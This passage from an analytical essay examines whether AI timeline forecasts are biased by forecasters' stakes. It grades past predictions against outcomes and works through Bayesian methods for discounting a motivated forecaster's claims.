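A single survey can't separate these explanations, because the respondents have already chosen their jobs, received their shares and met their colleagues. Researchers would learn more by asking the same people for a date before they join an AI company, again after a year or two, and once more after they leave. The table shows how their dates should compare with those of similar people who never joined, under each explanation.

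| Explanation | Before joining | After joining | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already earlier | No further change | No further change |
| Better information | No difference | Earlier or later, depending on what they learn | Keeps the change until the public catches up |
| Financial motive | No difference | Earlier | Later again after they sell their shares |
| Pressure from colleagues | No difference | Closer to their colleagues' dates | Closer to their new colleagues' dates |
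| Planning fallacy | No difference | Earlier for their own company's system | Later again for that company's system |

The comparison group matters because a new model can change everyone's dates in the same month. The best comparison would be with people who turned down a job offer or narrowly missed getting one. They probably started with similar beliefs and skills to those who took jobs, although people who turn down an offer may do so because they doubt the company will succeed.

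New employees of AI companies tend to receive shares and access to secret results at about the same time, so a change in their forecasts after joining could come from either. Comparing them with contractors who see the same systems but receive no shares would help separate the two causes. Tracking employees who sell their shares would also help, because a sale removes much of their financial interest without changing what they know. If an employee's forecast moved later soon after she sold, and the forecasts of colleagues who kept their shares did not, money would be a likely cause.

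People who leave are harder to study. An employee may resign because she no longer thinks AGI is close, so a later forecast from her wouldn't show that leaving changed her mind. Layoffs that close a whole team would give cleaner evidence, because the company doesn't choose whom to lay off by their timelines.

A study like this would need about 110 people who joined a company between two surveys and 110 who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, if joining moves people's dates three years earlier on average and changes in dates between surveys have a standard deviation of eight years. LEAP surveys the same people regularly, but its second wave had fewer than 60 industry professionals, so probably too few of them will change jobs. The surveys of AI researchers are large enough to include many future company employees. To follow them, the organisers would need respondents' permission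 to contact them again and a way to link their answers without revealing who they are.

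## Which way have past AI forecasts missed?

No one has yet tracked AI researchers as they move into and out of company jobs, so the best evidence on motives comes from forecasts whose dates have already passed. A forecast's signed error is the predicted date minus the actual date, so it is negative when the forecast was too early. If people's stakes push them towards early dates, forecasters with a lot at stake should have negative errors, and more negative ones than people with little at stake who answered the same questions. The comparison is needed because everyone may have been too early for the same honest reason.

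### Forecasts that came too early

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, have a reputation for absurd overconfidence. They proposed that ten men spend two months studying how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in that time. They were asking the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for the workshop, so they had an obvious reason to sound confident.

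Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the proposal wildly inaccurate but think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time. One organiser, Claude Shannon, had founded information theory, and another, Nathaniel Rochester, had designed IBM's 701 computer. Computers were already doing mathematics that people considered highly skilled, and nobody yet knew that parsing an English sentence would be much harder for them. Armstrong and colleagues mainly fault the organisers for leaving out their doubts. The 701 had only 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected such a machine to think had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. An expert who wasn't seeking a grant might have made the same mistake.

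Later claims were bolder and easier to score. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had both attended the workshop, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years, which was at least 41 years too early. That same year, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus correctly predicted that early successes would run into unexpected difficulties and the field's optimism would fade, as it had before. He had no background in AI and nothing to gain from its success. In this case the outsider did better than the people with careers at stake, which is what we would expect if the charge of motivated reasoning were true.

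In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who was working part-time for Google, made the best-known failed forecast of the deep-learning era. He said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed, mainly because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The Ledger is an anonymous website that uses two AI models to check its verdicts. Hinton's advice was bad, since there is now a shortage of radiologists. But the headcount doesn't quite test his prediction that deep learning would do the work better, because a hospital could buy software that reads scans better than its staff and still need more staff.

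In March 2024 Elon Musk posted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". A month later he told an interviewer "probably next year, within two years". His company xAI was raising billions of dollars that spring. AI Forecast Ledger marks the 2025 version as missed, and the longer deadline passed in April 2026. Musk didn't say how to measure "smarter", so he could dispute the verdict. But an AI that outdid every human at everything would meet most definitions of AGI, and in 2026 even the heads of rival companies still predicted AGI for a later year.

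Dario Amodei's forecast is more seriously disputed. In March 2025 he said that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within 12 months. AI Forecast Ledger marks the first part, which was due by September 2025, as missed. Amodei said in October 2025 that it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. But he had not limited the prediction to those companies when he made it, and most listeners would have taken "the code" to mean code in general. The answer also depends on whether one counts all the code that AI generates, including scripts used once and deleted, or only the code that engineers keep. On the most generous reading, his signed error was close to zero, though outsiders would have to trust Anthropic's own count.

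Graders can also disagree about almost the same claim. The ledger lists Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as missed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) rated as fairly accurate their own scenario's claim that coding and research agents would begin to transform their professions in 2025. They cited Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was bringing in over $500 million a year by September.

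### Why lists of failures lean one way

The ledger covers 11 forecasts, chosen for being the "loudest". Only five have been resolved, and four of those missed. This is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because forecasts become famous partly by being extreme, and extreme forecasts fail more often. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich, publishes about ten predictions a year, and his team later grades all of them. Of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, the team graded 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. Benaich profits when AI does well, and his team is grading its own predictions, but it can't leave out the failures because it grades every prediction.

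Another, less obvious flaw is that such lists never count a forecast as too late. Someone who says that AI will do something by 2025 is wrong only if it hasn't happened by then. If it happens in 2023, the list records a hit, and if it happens without anyone having predicted it, the list records nothing. The only errors in a list of "by this year" claims will therefore be forecasts that were too early, even if its forecasters are too late just as often.

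The only hit on the ledger is Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard that July with 35 points out of 42. But in a bet with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky had put the chance at only 16% or more, while Christiano put it at about 8%. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth, but calling his forecast a hit hides that someone who gives an event a 16% chance doesn't expect it to happen.

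### Forecasts that came too late

Survey questions can have the opposite flaw. Respondents asked how many years it will be until AI can do something cannot answer with a date in the past. If AI can already do it, or is about to, they can only err by giving a date that is too late.

The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers when AI would be able to write simple Python code from a specification and some examples. According to 80,000 Hours, those surveyed in 2022 expected this around 2027, and those surveyed in 2023 expected it in 2025. AI could arguably do it in 2023 and definitely could by 2024, so the 2022 forecast was three or four years too late. The error is larger under the survey's definition, because Grace and colleagues told respondents that a task was feasible if a leading lab "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". A task that AI could do in 2024 was therefore feasible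 in 2023 at the latest, and perhaps already when the researchers answered in 2022.

These researchers had careers in AI, and some had shares in AI companies. If these interests made their forecasts earlier, other errors more than offset the effect. But Python is only one task, and people picked it afterwards because AI had already done it. Nobody can yet score the forecasts for tasks that AI still can't do, and those may turn out to have been too early.

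In the same surveys, the combined forecast from 2016 gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2025. HLMI didn't arrive by then, but that doesn't mean the forecast was too early, because nine out of ten events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 10% chance don't happen.

The forecast from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model also looks too late so far, because of one input. A commenter on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's later assessment of the model. Cotra came close on the price of computation and on how much companies would spend, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and Alexander puts the real figure at 200%. She had relied on a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By 2020 researchers had already found the easy improvements in image recognition, while frontier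 systems still had plenty of room to improve.

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress has a large effect on the forecast. In the round-number illustration of Cotra's model, where training requires 10^10 times more computation than anyone can afford, the wait is 26 years if algorithms improve by 30% a year and about 13 if they improve by 200%. Cotra knew the rate was uncertain and rounded it down, even though she worked for a foundation that funded AI safety and an early date would have made it easier to raise the alarm. If a motive influenced her, it was more likely a wish to seem cautious than to alarm people.

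More recent forecasts have also been too low. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The size of the miss is uncertain because the benchmark's makers keep adding problems, so the two figures may refer to different sets.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. By 8 May Anthropic's Mythos preview had reached 3.1 hours, already above the public's forecast. A further improvement of about 10%, which would take 16 days if horizons double every four months, would pass the experts' forecast as well.

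### Insiders and outsiders on the same questions

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a fairer comparison, because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions at the same time. By late 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group gave to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the Mathematical Olympiad.

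| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who had no careers in AI to protect, were further off on every question. The four results aren't independent, though, because all the forecasts predate ChatGPT, and anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed on all four questions.

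The tournament's climate questions make it harder to conclude that the experts simply knew better. The median domain expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

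In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. People who work on a technology may tend to be too optimistic about it, either because optimists choose the field or because they have a motive to believe in it. AI may simply have progressed fast enough for the optimists' forecasts to be closer. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

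A second comparison comes from AI Digest, a website that asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast AI progress to the end of that year. It recruited them mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If fear or excitement makes people exaggerate progress, this group should have forecast more progress than occurred.

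| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
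| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest helped write, reports that forecasters were too bullish about SWE-bench Verified, nearly exact on two of the other benchmarks, and too cautious on the remaining two. Flawed questions may have held down the SWE-bench Verified scores.

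The forecasters underestimated revenue the most. The survey had given them a figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old, and many seem to have doubled or tripled it. Epoch AI estimates that the true starting figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also expected about three times as much public concern as there was, perhaps because people who think about AI all day overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

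Epoch AI also split the group by timeline. People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later. Their accuracy scores on the benchmark questions averaged −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the later group. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

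This is the most direct test so far of whether people with short timelines also make exaggerated near-term forecasts, and it found no clear difference in accuracy between respondents with earlier and later dates for HLMI. But 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, and someone who expected it in 2031 counted as having a later date. The survey therefore can't show how their accuracy compares with that of people who expect HLMI in 2080.

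Neither comparison includes the heads of AI companies, who have the most money at stake. In Todd's tally, which did include them, their forecasts were slightly too early. 80,000 Hours likewise describes company leaders as historically too optimistic but "most right recently".

The record therefore supports part of the charge. Leaders have tended to predict advances too early, and people closer to AI have usually expected faster progress than people further away. But the ordinary experts and enthusiasts in these comparisons were mostly too late or about right, and since 2022 the people with the least at stake have often been the least accurate. A reader who discounted every forecast from people with a stake in 2022 and listened only to the superforecasters would have had a worse picture of the next three years.

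### *AI 2027*, graded by its own authors

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each quantity, they calculated how fast it had moved relative to the prediction. Overall, they put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the nine months of progress that the scenario forecast between its publication in April 2025 and the end of that year would take about 14 months, so its dates were about five months too early by the end of 2025. The scenario has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At the slower pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

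The overall figure combines very different results. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. It predicted yearly revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. It predicted that a company would be worth $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that value in October. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real lead at two months or less.

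Lifland and Kokotajlo had to make grading choices that could have changed the result. Averaging all 15 numerical predictions individually gives a pace of 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so they preferred to average within each category first, which gave a lower figure. For METR's time horizons, the pace was 104% when they used a typical run of their original model and 66% when they used the line they had published, which contained an error.

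The AI Futures Project gave itself a poor score for its forecast of how much AI speeds up the writing of AI software, mainly because it had since lowered its estimate of how useful AI was in early 2025. In reply to a reader, the group said it had arguably graded the forecast "unfairly harshly".

Forecasters who grade their own predictions have an incentive to be lenient. Armstrong and colleagues found that the predictions in inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book did surprisingly well when volunteers graded them, but that Kurzweil's own assessment was very inaccurate. Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet of their numerical predictions and outcomes, so readers can redo the calculation. Their verdict that most of their scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace is harder to check, and some of those predictions were already true when they published. By August 2026, Kokotajlo thought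 events were moving at more like 75% of the predicted speed, though this was also his own group's estimate.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade. It rates one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade.

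Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like* forecast how AI would develop over the following five years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that by 2025 the post could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. Alexander helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post, which suggests that it also impressed people outside his circle. But OpenAI may also have liked his prediction that AI would advance quickly.

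### What revisions show

The way forecasters revise their dates can also be evidence of bias. A person who gives an event a 30% chance today should expect her future estimates to average 30%. If she expects to raise her estimate next year, she should raise it now. So when someone keeps revising forecasts in the same direction, the earlier ones were probably biased in the opposite direction, unless a series of surprises happened to favor the same revision.

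Comparing old and new median dates requires an adjustment, because the median moves later as time passes without AGI. Suppose a forecaster's median is three years away, and she thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. If a year passes without AGI, her median is still three years away, so the date has moved a year later even though she has learned nothing surprising. Only a shift of more than a year would suggest that her original date was too early.

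Kokotajlo's revisions are hard to follow because his posts give dates for several milestones, and press reports tend to mix them up.

| When he gave it | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| January 2026 | AGI | End of 2030 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

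The figures for January and February 2026 describe different events, so they don't show that his forecast moved earlier. His median for AGI moved at least three years later during 2025. The passage of time explains about one year of that, and the rest suggests that his forecast at the start of 2025 was too early by his later standards.

In April 2026 he brought forward his date for the automated coder, in an AI Futures Project post subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Later that year he also brought forward his date for a superhuman AI researcher. These changes are more consistent with reacting strongly to news than with always leaning the same way. He may overreact, as the economists studied by Bordalo and colleagues did.

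In October 2022, the median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of a "weakly general" AI was 2028. The median moved later between 2025 and July 2026, but it was still in 2028, so the predicted wait had shrunk from about six years to two. If users had been constantly postponing an event they hoped for, the wait would have stayed about the same.

The Metaculus date for the stronger version of AGI moved differently. 80,000 Hours reports that it was 50 years away in 2020 but had moved up to 2031 by December 2024. By July 2026 it had slipped to October 2032, a delay roughly equal to the time that had passed. The much larger shift towards an earlier date before that suggests that the 2020 forecast was far too late, or at least that Metaculus users came to think so.

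AI researchers have moved some of their forecasts earlier and others later. Their date for HLMI moved earlier in every survey after 2016, although the passage of time without HLMI should by itself have pushed it later. But Grace and colleagues also asked about 18 narrower tasks in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the dates for 15 of them moved later. Researchers may have been too optimistic about those tasks in 2016. The survey format may also be responsible, because the organisers kept asking about every task even if AI could arguably do it already. Respondents who don't know that AI can already do a task will give a new future date for it each time.

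Superforecasters, who have less at stake than AI experts, have recently raised their estimates of AI's importance by more. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups on its LEAP panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap fell by about half in nine months, mostly because the superforecasters moved toward the experts' view.

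### From benchmarks to human-level AI

Almost all of these scored forecasts concern tests, revenue or narrow tasks over a few years. Two people can agree on every benchmark forecast and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Mechanize's Ege Erdil, who has argued for multi-decade timelines. They disagree more about what a high score means than about how quickly scores will rise. The tasks in RE-Bench are much tidier than real AI research, so forecasters who predicted its scores almost exactly may still be wrong about when AI can do the research.

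Short-term accuracy also doesn't seem to show whose long-range views are best. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view of the long term.

Nobody can measure how early or late forecasts of human-level AI were until it arrives. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom has said that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence. That second result would count much more against anyone who was confident of an early date. For example, a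 company head who gave AGI an 80% chance by 2030 would have given its absence 20%, so the result would favour the superforecasters over him by about five to one.

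## How should a forecast be corrected for the forecaster's motives?

A company head who says in 2026 that human-level AI is less than five years away may be right, but his listeners have to decide what to think before 2031. A listener can allow for his motive and still learn something from him. This is better than accepting the claim because he knows more than she does, or ignoring it because he is selling something, as some people do. With a few guesses, she can estimate how much weight to give the claim.

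### What a motivated claim is worth

The listener needs to guess how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem then says

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose she gives human-level AI a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) of arriving within five years, and then hears someone say it will. The percentages in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

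| Speaker | Would say it if true | Would say it if false | Likelihood ratio | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company head who gains from the claim | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 24% |
| Disinterested expert | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| Someone speaking against interest | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |

The company head's motive makes his claim weak evidence, but doesn't make it evidence against what he says. His claim should lower her probability only if he would be more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true, and it is hard to see why he would be.

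She would learn more if he stopped making the claim. On these numbers, he would keep quiet 10% of the time if AI were close and 30% of the time if it weren't, so his silence should lower her probability that AI is close from 20% to about 8%.

The same method works for sceptics. Suppose a professor known for doubting AI would say "not within five years" 95% of the time if that were true and 80% of the time if it were false. A listener who gave human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years should lower that only to about 17% after hearing him say it.

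A statement against interest is strong evidence because people seldom make one without a good reason. The speaker in the last row might be a sceptic who has built a career on arguing that AI is far away. But a listener can easily misjudge a speaker's interests. A sceptic who changes sides gets a lot of attention. If that would lead him to make the claim 20% of the time when it was false, the listener should give it a 38% chance of being true instead of 71%.

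The best source for these percentages would be a record of what similar speakers said about questions whose answers are now known. For company leaders, that record consists of a few short-term promises, so any likelihood ratio for their AGI claims is partly a guess.

### Correcting a date

Most forecasters give a date instead of a yes or no. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the listener expects human-level AI in 20 years, with a standard deviation of 10 years, and a speaker says five years. She thinks honest forecasts of this kind miss by about 10 years in either direction (the noise). She also thinks people in the speaker's position give dates about five years too early, with a standard deviation of five years on that figure.

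She first takes out the expected bias, which turns his five years into 10. Then she moves from her own estimate towards 10 by a fraction *w*, where

w = (her variance) / (her variance + noise variance + bias variance) = 100 / (100 + 100 + 25) = 0.44

Her new estimate is 20 − 0.44 × 10, or 15.6 years. Without the correction for motive, she would have moved halfway from 20 to five, to 12.5 years. The correction adds about three years, but she still expects human-level AI more than four years sooner than she did before he spoke. Her estimate would have stayed at 20 years only if she thought forecasts from people like him were typically 15 years too early.

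Suppose ten people in his position all say five years. Their honest errors tend to cancel, so averaging their forecasts reduces the noise variance from 100 to 10. But if they all own shares in AI companies and socialize with the same people, their bias doesn't cancel.

| What she hears and how she treats it | Fraction moved | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker, no correction | 0.50 | 12.5 years |
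| One speaker, corrected for bias | 0.44 | 15.6 years |
| Ten speakers with one shared bias | 0.74 | 12.6 years |
| Ten speakers, biases wrongly treated as independent | 0.89 | 11.1 years |

The mistake in the last row shifts her estimate by only a year and a half, but it also makes her too sure of it, with a standard deviation of 3.3 years when it should be 5.1. If a thousand such people said five years, the correct estimate would still be about 12 years, because hearing from more people doesn't show her how biased they all are.

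Shared bias is a realistic worry. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI labs share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. Sceptical professors in the same department can make correlated errors for the same reasons.

The bell curves in this example are a simplification, and a careful forecaster would correct the whole distribution instead of one number.

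### Discounts that people have proposed

AI Impacts compared groups of forecasters and concluded that selection could make AGI researchers' dates up to about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers. 80,000 Hours proposes a much smaller correction for company leaders, expecting progress to be slower than they say, "but maybe only by a few years". A third approach is to exclude people with a stake in the outcome and use superforecasters' dates.

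Suppose someone building AGI at a company says in 2026 that it will arrive in 2030. These approaches would give very different dates.

| Approach | Resulting date |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts' discount for AGI researchers | As late as 2050 |
| 80,000 Hours' discount for company leaders | Early to mid-2030s |
| Superforecasters' median in spring 2026, assuming AGI arrives before 2100 | 2047 |

AI Impacts' figure of two decades is an upper limit drawn from a small, old set of predictions. AI Impacts also says that its reason for expecting bias applies only to predictions that rely on personal judgement, not to those made by an explicit procedure that other people can check.

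80,000 Hours considered how well company leaders had predicted recent progress, which is a more relevant record. Its discount therefore has the best support of the three for forecasts of the next few years. It has much less support for forecasts of AGI, because a leader whose products each arrive six months later than predicted could still be wrong about AGI by 20 years.

Relying on superforecasters avoids the problem of financial incentives but discards whatever company leaders know. In the example with likelihood ratios, even the most self-interested speaker's claim shifted the estimate by four percentage points. 80,000 Hours also says that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament knew less about AI and had already wrongly predicted the growth of computing power used in training. Knowing AI and knowing how to forecast are different skills, and Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical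 basis for deciding how much weight each deserves. 80,000 Hours puts some weight on every group, which is reasonable as long as readers remember that the groups aren't independent.

### How corrections go wrong

A correction can make a forecast worse if it applies to only one side. The listener in the earlier example expects human-level AI in 20 years, while an engineer at an AI company tells her five years and a sceptical professor tells her 35. Suppose each man has a bias of five years towards the date that suits him, with the same uncertainties as before. Correcting both forecasts leaves her at 20 years, and so does correcting neither, because the two biases cancel. But correcting only the engineer's forecast moves her to 22.5 years, and correcting only the professor's moves her to 17.5.

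People rarely think of the corrections that would count against their own view. Someone who doubts short timelines can easily list biases towards early dates, such as share options, hype and excitable friends, while someone who believes in them can as easily list biases towards late dates, such as fear of looking like a crank, the wish to sound sober, and ignorance of how technology has developed in the past. One forum commenter thought the biases towards late dates were stronger overall, but said he would still rather think the question through than guess which biases are strongest and adjust for them.

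Another common mistake is to correct for the same bias twice. The gap that AI Impacts measured between the forecasts of AGI researchers and others already includes any effect of selection, hope and the planning fallacy, so a reader who adds 20 years for selection and then another five for the planning fallacy has corrected for the planning fallacy twice. A reader can also repeat a correction that the forecaster has already made. When Eli Lifland gave a median of about 2060 in 2021, he had already allowed for the short timelines of the people around him, so a reader who moved the date later for the same reason would have overcorrected.

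Double counting can also make a forecast too early. Suppose the company head in the first table repeats his claim in ten interviews. A listener who multiplies her odds by 1.3 each time would go from 20% to about 76%, although she has learned almost nothing since the first interview. Deference causes a similar problem among forecasters. If Alice moves her date towards Bob's and Bob then moves his towards Alice's, Bob is partly deferring to his own earlier view. One forum commenter says that to avoid this he usually gives probabilities closer to what he would believe without deferring to anyone.

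The most serious mistake is to discount an argument that the reader could check. A reader who has rerun an engineer's calculation and found no error has no reason to discount it because the engineer holds share options.

A forecaster's motives may affect which data he publishes, even if the data are accurate. Suppose there are ten relevant trends, five pointing to an early date and five to a late one, and he accurately describes only three of the early ones. A reader who checks those three will find them correct but still get a lopsided picture. The remedy is to look for the missing trends, which people who disagree with him have probably already collected. This takes longer than guessing how much to discount his forecast, but it can show whether he left out contrary evidence.

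### Correcting one's own forecast

A forecaster knows more about her own motives than her readers do, but she is also the person most likely to be misled by them. Resolving to be fair doesn't seem to help much. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People usually find more faults in the study they dislike. Asking the participants to be as objective as possible didn't reduce this bias, but asking them whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result removed it.

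When a forecaster dismisses a poor benchmark score because the test was flawed, she can ask whether she would have looked for flaws after a good one. She can also publish the dates she would get from assumptions she doesn't favour. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model gave a median of about 2050 under her best-guess assumptions, about 2090 under conservative ones and about 2040 under aggressive ones. Her best-guess probability for 2036 was 18%, within a range of 2% to 45%. Readers could see how much reasonable choices might change the forecast, whatever her reasons for preferring her best guess.

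Considering the opposite doesn't always correct a forecast enough. In the thesis study, students who imagined everything going as badly as possible still underestimated how long they would take to finish.

It also helps to wait as long as possible before settling on a date. A forecaster who begins with 2029 will tend to notice reasons for 2029. She could instead write down the evidence and choose the inputs to her model before she calculates anything. The experiments that Ziva Kunda reviewed give this some support. In two of them, warning people that they would have to justify their judgements reduced bias only if the warning came before they saw the evidence. But anyone who has worked on timelines for years already has a date in mind. She could ask colleagues who don't know her date to choose some of the inputs, though they probably have dates in mind too.

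Rules written in advance can limit how much a forecaster reinterprets the evidence afterwards. Such rules seem to have helped in medicine. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, when researchers could choose which outcome to emphasise after seeing the results, 17 of 30 trials reported a benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register the main outcome in advance, two of 25 did. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

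Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume late dates for human-level AI should revise their assumptions if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. A fair rule also needs to include evidence that would make the date later. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. She thinks AI is 70% likely to reach a certain test score by next December if human-level AI is that close, and 20% likely if it isn't. She should write down now that she will raise her forecast to 47% if AI reaches the score and lower it to 9% if it doesn't. If she only ever wants to write down the increase, she is probably biased.

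Disclosure is easy but less effective than people assume. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the foundation Open Philanthropy, noted in a forecast of transformative AI that many of the reports he relied on came from his own organisation. Readers who know this can look for other sources. But in a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A forecaster who discloses that she owns shares in an AI company therefore still has to correct for their influence on her forecast, rather than rely on her readers to do it.

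Besides financial interests, a useful disclosure would include the forecaster's employer, the positions she has defended in public, and what she would lose by changing her mind. A sceptic who owns no shares may have more to disclose on these points than an engineer.

Short-range questions give a forecaster feedback that questions about AGI's arrival can't. If she predicts 20 benchmark scores and revenue figures a year ahead and most turn out lower than she expected, she is probably too bullish about AI in general. Feedback doesn't correct everyone's bias, though. The football fans, for example, stayed overoptimistic for a whole season. Feedback on short-range questions also can't reveal a bias that affects only forecasts of the distant future, and in the 2022 tournament people's short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their long-range views.

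### Bets

A bet makes an exaggerated forecast costly. If a founder says AGI is 90% likely by 2030 but won't bet on it at even odds, he may not believe his forecast. He could also dislike gambling or doubt that the other person will pay, so a refusal is only weak evidence.

Someone who bets that AGI will arrive soon may gain nothing from winning, because he can't collect if AI kills everyone and won't need the money if it makes everyone rich. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose Ann gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years, Ben gives it 5%, and both could earn 5% a year on their savings. Ben gives Ann $1,000 now, and she pays him back a larger sum in five years if human-level AI hasn't arrived. Ben should accept any repayment above about $1,340, and Ann any repayment below about $2,550, so any sum between those amounts would suit them both.

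But if Ann can borrow $1,000 from a bank at 8% a year, she will owe about $1,470 after five years. She has no reason to offer Ben more than that, even if she thinks money will hardly matter once human-level AI arrives. The repayment would therefore have to fall between $1,340 and $1,470, and Ben would have to trust her to pay it. A bet that offers both of them so little won't reveal much about what they believe.

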